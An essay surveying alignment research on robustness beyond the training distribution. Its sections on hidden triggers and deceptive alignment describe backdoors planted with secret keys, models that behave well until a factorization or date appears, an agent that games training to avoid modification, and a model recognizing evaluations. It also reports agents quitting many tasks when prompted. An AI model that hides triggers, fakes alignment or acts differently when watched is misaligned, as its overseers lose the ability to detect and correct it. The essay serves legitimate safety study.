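The worry is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same short title as the 2020 paper, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought a forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Three later scholars replied that an accurate forecast can exist in principle if outcomes depend continuously on forecasts.

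Suppose an app predicts a delay of $\theta$ minutes on a road, and because some drivers then avoid the road, the actual delay is $30 - 0.5\,\theta$. A forecast of 20 minutes comes true. An app that starts at 22 and then always forecasts the last delay it observed will predict 19, 20.5 and 19.75, approaching 20. If drivers react more strongly and the delay is $50 - 1.5\,\theta$, a forecast of 20 would still come true, but the same app goes from 22 to 17, 24.5 and 13.25, moving further from 20 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove general conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a model that is accurate for the outcomes it causes.

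*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and proves that accurate predictions can always be made efficiently, however they influence the data. But it also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. If a forecast that a bank will fail makes its depositors withdraw their money, the forecast may be accurate and still do harm.

Worst-case training can allow for performative effects by using a set of possible maps $D(\cdot)$ in place of a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) proves the corresponding guarantee. It holds if the set contains the true map, so the trainer has to know roughly how the world will respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies a trainer who knows the parameters of the map only to within intervals of total length $\epsilon$. The error bound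 has a term proportional to $\epsilon$, and a matching negative result shows that every learning algorithm can incur a large excess error for some parameters in those intervals.

Retraining is the better reply for traffic forecasts, because a wrong forecast does little harm and shows how drivers respond. It helps less when a single deployment could do irreversible damage, since the trainer learns the true response only by deploying the model. The theorems are also about predictors, and nobody has proved comparable results for an agent that can act on the people and institutions around it in ways its designers did not model.

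### Inputs that nobody can find

An uncertainty set can include situations that no search could find. Paul Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes it as having no known factorization. A model could behave well unless its input contains the two factors, which it can check with a single multiplication. Even an adversary who knew this rule would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. But someone might publish the factors one day, and they could then appear in the model's input. Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model might also behave well until its input shows that a certain date has passed.

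Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build something similar by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input carries a certain signal. In their illustration, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits in any application so that the model approves it.

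One construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who lacks the key and can only query the models cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The paper's other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who can read every parameter and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. Those proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, are hard, and they do not cover modern language models. In all of the paper's constructions, someone plants the backdoor on purpose.

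Training a robust classifier can also be hard, even when everyone is honest. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, prove that for a broad range of tasks, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few examples if one exists, though finding it may take exponential time. They also construct two tasks where learning a robust classifier is computationally intractable. *Computational limitations in robust classification and win-win results* describes tasks that have an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. One of its proofs assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

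### Would ordinary training hide a trigger?

The obvious reply is that ordinary training doesn't plant cryptographic triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which Christiano himself co-wrote with Hilton and others, is one of the papers that support this reply. In the paper, an attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then alters the function's output on the trigger while changing at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs overall. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

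Without limits on computing time, the defender can win almost always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available functions are. With limited time, the defender can still win whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a method of scrambling programs) exist.

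Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to reverse-engineer them. But a developer can inspect the whole training process, which might reveal what is hidden in the finished network.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more direct argument against hidden triggers. Suppose an attacker installs a secret rule only through the labels on training examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attack fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion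 parameters, as rules based on one secret position became easier to install, they also became easier to recover. When recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, attack and recovery both stayed at chance.

Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labeled examples of the trigger, which a developer lacks when nobody knows that a trigger exists. The theorem also does not apply to Christiano's imagined model, which would not learn its rule from training examples that contain the factors, because nobody has such examples. The model would have to look for a sign that training was over and choose the rule itself. No theorem shows that this will happen or rules it out.

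Recognizing such a rule may be enough to reject the model, even if nobody can produce an input that triggers it. The pseudo-inputs in Christiano's proposal serve this purpose by describing a situation without constructing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a related programme, which analyses a network's mechanism instead of inferring from a sample of inputs that its average behaviour is good. The computational results therefore count more heavily against methods that only test a model than against methods that can show how it works.

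### Behaviour that nobody can score

Suppose the trainer can produce a new situation but cannot tell whether the system behaved well in it. The trainer then has to use a judge's estimate of the loss. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$ anywhere in the set, and the highest expected loss according to the judge is $\hat V$, the true expected loss is at most

$$\hat V + e.$$

If losses run from 0 to 1 and the judge might mistake the worst outcome for the best, then $e = 1$ and the guarantee is empty. A judge that is right on average does not help much, because training favours policies that the judge rates highly, including those that exploit its mistakes.

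Plaut considers having someone supervise every action during deployment, which would avoid the need to score everything in advance. But there would be too few people, they would often be too slow, and an AI supervisor might misgeneralize in the same new situations. Plaut instead proposes that the agent recognize when it is uncertain and ask for help.

The most promising reply is to require only that the system avoid catastrophe, which, like Christiano's standard of acceptable behaviour, is a weaker requirement than performing well. The judge can then make many mistakes as long as it errs on the safe side. Suppose it reviews 1,000 plans, of which 10 would be catastrophic, and rejects 200, including all 10. It has wrongly rejected 190 plans but prevented every catastrophe. This makes the system less useful, which may be tolerable.

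This reply also helps with the vase, because a robot that avoids breaking anything unfamiliar doesn't need to know whether the vase matters. But the derivation about policies that agree on $S$ still applies to the weaker requirement, since "never cause a catastrophe" is also a loss function. The weaker requirement is easier to meet because it leaves a wide margin between acceptable behaviour and disaster. Whether that margin holds outside $S$ depends on inductive bias, unless someone can verify the system by other means. The system also needs a safe fallback, and doing nothing is not always safe.

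### The argument from safe training to dangerous deployment

Alignment researchers usually make the sceptical argument about systems that plan. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for a learned system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, called the mesa-objective. The objective used to train the system is the base objective. If the two objectives produce similar behaviour only in training, the system is pseudo-aligned, which roughly corresponds to having a proxy goal.

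They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects to be modified if it doesn't. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. Training lasts two episodes and deployment lasts three. If the agent goes to B in training, the trainer changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B in every deployment episode, it reaches B three times.

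Such an agent is the hardest case for worst-case training because it deliberately matches a good policy on $S$. In every situation in $S$, bad behaviour could lead to the agent being modified. If the agent can tell when that threat is absent, adding more training situations does not cover the ones in which it would behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could remove every clue. The agent might notice that it has moved from a simulation to the real world, that it has been running for longer than before, or that its programmers no longer correct its errors.

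Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, it must know that training selects for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A developer could try to prevent the last condition by continuing to check and retrain the system during deployment. They reply that the system could still expect the threat to end if it found a way to escape modification altogether. They present the three conditions as possible, leave open how likely the conditions are, and call their analysis of how training would lead to deception speculative.

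They also argue that adversarial training becomes harder as the intended objective becomes more complex. If that objective takes $n$ bits to describe, up to $2^n - 1$ objectives have shorter descriptions, and training may reach those more easily. With $n = 40$, that is about a trillion. However, one situation can expose many wrong objectives at once. If every situation eliminated half of those remaining, about 40 situations would be enough. The exponential count is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not prove that the number of situations must be exponential. It also does not account for deceptive systems, which would pass all the tests.

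Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that training alone cannot align a powerful system, because the dangerous domains where it will operate present problems outside its training distribution. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which a system could really succeed at going rogue. A developer cannot safely train on such an input, because one failure could be the catastrophe that training was meant to prevent. The developer can use a simulation instead, but then the guarantee depends on the system treating the simulation and the real opportunity alike.

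That dependence is real, but it does not prove that a system will treat safe and dangerous situations differently. Good behaviour might carry over from one to the other, just as a CoinRun agent trained with modestly varied coin positions learned to collect coins in places where it had never seen them. In the version of his essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle, given a century and unlimited retries. But he claims that researchers are not on course to solve them in time and will have to succeed on the first critical try.

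Christiano is more hopeful that a method could work without relying on networks to generalize well. In *My research methodology*, he observes that most techniques for avoiding deceptive systems depend on what neural networks happen to learn. He looks for competitive training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they would produce a deceptive system. Such a method would make the conjecture about inductive bias irrelevant. Without one, the sceptic's conclusion depends on how trained systems generalize.

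## Caution in unfamiliar situations

A system does not have to perform well in a situation outside its uncertainty set. It could instead recognize that the situation is unfamiliar and do nothing, or it could ask for help, as Plaut proposes, and act cautiously until help arrives. One person could then supervise many systems, because only those in unfamiliar situations would need attention.

How much asking for help reduces the loss depends mostly on how often the agent recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose 10% of the situations in deployment are unfamiliar. In each of them, the agent gets it wrong and incurs a loss of 1 unless it asks for help, which incurs a loss of 0.05. If it never asks, these situations add 0.1 to its average loss. If it recognizes 80% of them and asks for help, those add $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.004$, and the ones it misses add $0.1 \times 0.2 \times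 1 = 0.02$, which is five-sixths of the remaining loss.

### Pessimism over world models

The most general version of this idea takes the worst case over theories of how the world works, instead of over distributions of data. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with some degree of belief in each of a long list of world models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any sequence of actions. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as observations come in. At every step it does three things:

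1. It ranks the models by how strongly it believes them, and keeps the most plausible ones until their combined belief exceeds a chosen share $\beta$.
2. It works out the lowest value (expected discounted reward) that each policy would have in any of the models it kept, and picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
3. It considers deferring to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

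Take a delivery robot that can cross a bridge or make a detour, and that has four models of what will happen:

| World model | Belief | Value of the bridge | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are clear | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The bridge is busy | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The bridge collapses | 12% | 0 | 0.5 |
| A landslide hits the detour | 3% | 0.9 | 0 |

With $\beta = 80\%$ the robot keeps the top two models and takes the bridge, whose worst-case value is 0.8. With $\beta = 90\%$ it also keeps the third model, which lowers the bridge's worst-case value to 0, so it takes the detour. With $\beta = 98\%$ it keeps all four models. Both routes then have a worst-case value of 0, so it asks the mentor.

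The robot may also ask at 90%. Suppose it draws the model with clear routes and a mentor who would take the bridge. The mentor's value is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the robot's worst case of 0.5. If the random margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot has a 20% chance of deferring.

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened before, such as a particular disaster. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the agent's initial belief in $\mu_E$, then

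$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among its models. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor. The mentor could still cause $E$, but if the mentor never would, $E$ probably never happens.

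Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent does more than copy the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it.

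### What pessimism costs

The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including an enormous class of computable models, but then nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs. The agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models, for which the assumption is hard to defend. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve the results.

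The required pessimism can also be extreme. Suppose the agent initially believes in $\mu_E$ a millionth as strongly as in $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while so that belief in the true world grows, but the ratio between the two beliefs cannot change until $E$ happens. Even if the agent becomes almost certain of $\mu$, its belief in $\mu_E$ is still only about a millionth. A 99% assurance then requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999, which means the agent may disregard no more than a hundred-millionth of its belief.

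An agent that cautious would avoid much more than disasters. The proof doesn't depend on $E$ being bad, so it also applies to good events that are unprecedented, such as the first successful treatment of a disease. Cohen and Hutter mention that Gaskett (2003) found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in reinforcement learning. Their design lets the trainer make the agent less pessimistic, but the guarantee weakens as pessimism decreases.

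The approach is attractive for learned goals because world models predict rewards as well as observations, so the agent can keep rival theories of what earns reward. In CoinRun, the theory that the coin earns points and the theory that the end wall does both fit every training level. A pessimistic agent that kept both theories would collect a displaced coin and then, if the level continued, run to the wall, since this plan earns something under either theory. Cohen and Hutter make a similar informal argument about an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. If the agent also finds it plausible that reward depends on people being satisfied, the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is no higher than the value of seizing it under that theory.

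But this works because the agent holds its theories explicitly. Ordinary training produces a single network, and nothing forces it to represent a second theory of its goal.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, replaces the assumption that one model is exactly right with the much weaker assumption that the truth lies within at least one hypothesis, where each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Such a set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, every even-numbered signal might be zero while the odd-numbered signals can follow any pattern. An agent can learn and use this regularity without modelling the rest, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. The more a hypothesis leaves open, the weaker the guarantee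 it can support about the agent's performance.

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal (Dalrymple et al., 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to verifying a system. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. If the model leaves a quantity open between two limits, the proof has to cover every value between them. Such a proof would constrain a system's behaviour whatever goal the system had learned, which no amount of testing on selected situations can do. But the proof applies to the real world only as far as the model does, so even a correct proof gives no protection against a way of causing harm that the model leaves out.

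### Learning by asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't use Bayesian beliefs over world models. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

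Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, if an agent asks a mentor about only a vanishing fraction of situations, there are cases where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in another.

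Small risks add up over many steps. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks only 100 questions has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. If it guesses wrong about half the time, the expected number of catastrophes is about 12, and its chance of avoiding any catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

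The positive result needs two main assumptions. One is local generalization, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x, y)$ now stands for the payoff of action $y$ there, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, to keep learning. Otherwise it picks a candidate according to the weights. It takes the action this candidate recommends if the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation before, and asks the mentor if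 not.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own goes to zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question. The result on risk is stronger than the usual guarantee in learning theory, where only the average loss per step has to go to zero and the total can grow without limit. Plaut reports a later extension to environments where actions have permanent effects and the agent must also earn reward.

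How fast the bounds shrink depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. After a million steps, the bounds are 0.01 and 10% in one dimension, and about 0.5 and 72% in ten. An agent in ten dimensions could therefore still ask most of the time without exceeding the bounds. Real tasks may be easier than the worst case, but this can't be established from the theorem.

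The guarantee also depends on the right measure of similarity. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry much the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The agent has to detect unfamiliar situations as reliably as if it knew the ideal measure, even if it doesn't. Plaut calls the algorithm's need for perfect distances unrealistic. As with the transport ball, a poor measure hides the change that matters. For example, an agent that compared CoinRun levels pixel by pixel would see little reason to ask about a displaced coin.

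### Holding back when nobody can help

Mentors cost money and may be slow to respond. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only choose between its trained policy and abstaining. To abstain, the agent falls back on a safe default that always earns 0, whereas Kostin and colleagues' predictor ignored the input. The trained policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training, and that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. When it abstains, it doesn't find out what the policy would have earned.

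Abstaining does not always keep the agent's regret low. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, every situation is 1,000 units from training, and $L = 1$. The trained policy might earn 1 on every step, or it might lose 999 on every step. Trying it once would show which is true but could lose 999, while never trying it could forgo a total of 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per step goes to zero.

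If situations come from one fixed distribution, the algorithm does achieve this. It draws a trusted region around the training situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and divides the region into small cells. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it uses the trained policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there, and from then on it always abstains in that cell. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so the loss from any single mistake is not much more than $14L$.

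So the agent learns by making mistakes of limited size. The limit grows with the length of the run, because a longer run leaves more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough run can make up for any loss, so no error is irreparable for every run length. This assumption suits a trading system better than a patient or a society that may not survive the loss. They also say that their bound is most meaningful in few dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million steps, one logarithmic factor in the bound exceeds a trillion.

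### How the detectors missed the coin

All these theorems assume the agent can reliably tell what is unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether practical methods could do this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end wall and another on levels with the coin in random places. The second agent was the mentor and chose the action whenever the first asked for help.

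The first five measures of uncertainty were based on the agent's choice of action. Under one of them, for example, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The agent did better with each of the five than with no help, but it mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed from training.

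Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs. It barely improved on the five action-based measures when it examined the raw images. It did better when it examined the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, but its requests had no visible connection with the coin. Asking at random at each step beat the five earlier measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

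To find out what the earlier methods lacked, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One saw the image, and it asked in 11.4% of the steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's activations, and it asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both controllers beat every earlier method, so those methods had plenty of room for improvement.

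Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. The evidence is not conclusive, since a controller might not use information about the coin if ledges worked well enough. But the inference is plausible because the coin's position never made a difference in training, so the agent had no need to encode it separately from the wall. If they are right, the gap in training that produced the wrong goal also left a detector that relies on the agent's activations without evidence that the goal was wrong.

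Plaut reports a larger follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. Several established detectors, including Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple methods did best. One was the threshold on the most likely action. The other was to ask with a fixed probability $q$ at every step, which makes the chance of having asked by step $t$

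$$1 - (1-q)^t.$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that happens to run into the coin will probably finish the level before it asks, while one stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask eventually. Plaut therefore describes the method as asking for help after working on a task for a while without success.

That rule succeeds because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no damage, so the mentor can still go back for the coin. Plaut points this out and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies on reaching the wrong goal. A rule based on time could then bring in the mentor too late. Even in the harmless version, Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

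### Telling language models when to quit

Language models may be better able to notice their own uncertainty. Plaut describes a study of 15 models answering multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability a model gave to its chosen answer was a poor estimate of its chance of being right. But that probability still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it distinguished the two better in more capable models.

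Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether models that carry out tasks with software tools can act on such awareness. They gave 12 models 144 tasks in a simulated environment, with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were well-meant but left out important details. For example, a user might ask the model to give "Alice Smith" access for a delivery, without enough detail to identify the right person. A separate language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

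Telling the agents only that they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Safety rose by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by 0.03, when a longer instruction required them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission to quit does little to overcome.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results with the longer instruction:

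| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only 0.15 and became slightly more helpful. The overall helpfulness loss of 0.03 therefore understates the loss among the models that became most cautious.

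Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues explain that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which fits the low helpfulness scores before the change. The simulator was also set to make failure likely, so stopping was often the right choice. Quitting as often on everyday tasks that an agent usually completes would presumably reduce helpfulness much more.

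Plaut, who took part in the study, notes that it had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting. The gain may therefore come partly from the reminder to be careful. The study also used only one set of tasks. Still, adding a paragraph to a prompt takes little effort, and for several models the improvement was large. The experiment shows that some models can recognize an ambiguous request when told to look for one, but it did not test whether they can recognize that they have learned the wrong goal.

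### When stopping is dangerous, and when the agent has no wish to ask

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always safe, but a car that stops in fast traffic can cause a crash, and a surgical robot cannot safely stop halfway through an operation. Bonagiri and colleagues' agents could quit at any point, but quitting does not undo earlier steps. An agent that quits after closing one account but before opening its replacement may leave the user worse off than if it had never started.

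Plaut allows for this by letting "abstain" mean any fallback policy known to be safe, such as pulling over. A fallback is easier to design than a policy that does everything well, because it has much less to do. But it must work in situations nobody anticipated, so its designers face the problem of coverage again on a smaller scale.

Asking for help has a similar weakness when many systems rely on the same people. If each of 1,000 systems needs help 0.1% of the time, and at different times, one supervisor can cope. But a deployment shift, such as a pandemic or a sudden change in prices, tends to affect all of them together, and then 1,000 requests arrive at once. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects there to be commercial pressure to deploy them unsupervised.

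The most serious objection is that an agent with the wrong goal may prefer not to ask for help. Plaut concedes that such an agent would probably avoid asking and misreport its uncertainty. The reply is that caution belongs in the training that gives an agent its goals, and is not meant to catch agents that already have the wrong ones. If training leaves an agent uncertain about its objective, asking is useful because the agent can learn more about what to pursue.

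An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations would be a real improvement, and Cohen and Hutter's agent shows how this can work when the uncertainty is built in. But nobody has shown how to produce that uncertainty reliably in a trained network. The CoinRun agent showed little sign of uncertainty between two goals as it passed the coin. An external detector would not rely on the agent to ask, but it would need its own way to tell which changes matter. And if the agent learned to ask during training, that behavior may fail to carry over to new situations, just as the intended goal did.

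## Relying on broad training instead of a set

Large language models handle many requests that nobody anticipated, even though nobody specified an uncertainty set for them. Their developers trained them on very varied data, and much of what the models learned carried over to new requests. Some researchers expect goals to generalize in the same way. On this view, varied training and a favourable inductive bias can extend good behaviour beyond any neighbourhood of the training data that a designer could specify, and frequent retraining keeps deployment from drifting too far from that data.

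The CoinRun agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level is a small example. It learned to collect coins anywhere without an uncertainty set. Reweighting its training levels could never put a coin in the other four-fifths, and a transport ball would have to be wide enough to let coins move across most of a level. Broad training data seems to have helped some image models in a similar way, but other tasks can need much more variety, as the cheese maze showed.

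### Right until the next retraining

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and first author of the *Goal Misgeneralization* study, made the argument from retraining in the discussion under a forum post, *refactoring alignment attempt 2*. He was responding to the question of how a system could learn the right behaviour outside its training distribution when only its behaviour on that distribution affects training. Shah replied that a system has to be right only in the situations that actually happen, and only for a limited time, after which its developers can retrain it with what they have learned.

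Suppose the deployment distribution moves away from the training distribution by at most $v$ per month, the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and developers retrain every $N$ months on up-to-date data. The extra loss due to drift then never exceeds

$$L\,v\,N.$$

With $L = 2$ and $v = 0.01$, that is 0.24 for yearly retraining and 0.02 for monthly retraining. A developer who also wants worst-case training needs a radius of only $vN$. Shah would add adversarial training against such moderate shifts, better tools for inspecting networks, a better theory of why networks generalize, and checks such as running several models and acting only when they all agree. He accepts that this gives no formal guarantee for all situations, but thinks one is close to hopeless because it's hard even to define "all situations" in a way that leaves learning possible. Another participant agreed that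 a clean result would require assuming a distribution over inputs or specifying a set of perturbations.

The bound $LvN$ depends on gradual drift, but a pandemic can change the situations a system meets within weeks. Retraining also corrects a failure only after someone has noticed it. If 50 new kinds of situation each occur ten times, a system that fails on every new kind until it is retrained will fail 500 times without retraining. It will still fail 50 times if its developers retrain it after the first failure on each kind. That is a large improvement for a shopping assistant, but it does not help if one of the 50 first failures is irreversible.

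A further objection is that the system itself may change more than the world does. According to *breaking down the training deployment dichotomy*, the most important shift for safety is probably "cognitive", because a system thinks of new plans as it becomes smarter. Much of this shift could happen during training. Retraining more often reduces $v N$, but if each round also makes the system more capable, the system can then consider plans that no earlier round tested.

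*whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated* distinguishes gaps in the tasks that training covers from shifts between time periods, and describes a hypothetical developer who corrects a model's behaviour month by month. If the model ties each correction to the period it came from, the developer has to start retraining again every month. There is some evidence of models whose improvements do not carry over to later years.

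### Broadening the examples

Developers could also broaden the part of training meant to shape a model's values. Most of that training concerns ordinary conversations and small tasks. Supporters of broader training would add a modest share of examples about rarer decisions, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to gain power. They would also vary the setting, length and wording of every kind of example.

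Being outside the training distribution is a matter of degree. A network that has learned to recognize forks with three and five prongs will probably recognize one with four. A fork with two prongs is harder, and a wooden one seen from below is harder still. Training on broader examples leaves smaller gaps between known cases and extends the range they cover, so fewer situations in deployment are as unfamiliar as the wooden fork.

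But for a language model, it isn't clear what the edges are. Forks differ in their number of prongs, but nobody has a list of the ways conversations can differ. Widening training in every direction also greatly increases how much it has to cover. If situations varied along 100 independent dimensions, extending the range of each by 10% would multiply the volume by $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. A network that has found the feature that matters doesn't need such even coverage, but it may have found a narrower feature than its designers hoped. For example, training that rewards honesty could teach a model to be honest in general, or only when someone can check.

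The most troubling objection is that a model may recognize dramatic examples as tests. One critic thinks this has already happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, because training aimed at important safety behaviour seems to have made the model better at noticing evaluations. If so, the added examples taught it how to behave in tests, and a wider range of examples would help only if the model could not tell them from real use. Supporters reply that more varied contexts might make the two hard enough to tell apart, but they concede that the evidence so far is discouraging.

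### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI now states a version of this hope as an official aim. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says a model needs to understand what people intend and value so that it can "exercise good judgment" when its instructions give no explicit answer, without departing from what people want or escaping their oversight. The revised guidance rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care.

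OpenAI does not want this judgment to replace the user's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but should leave the decision to them. Another rule, directly relevant to the problem of recognizable tests, is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation.

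In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes much of the updated spec but objects that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. If honesty, obedience and avoiding harm all lead to the same reply, the example can't show which should take priority when they conflict. The original CoinRun levels had a similar problem.

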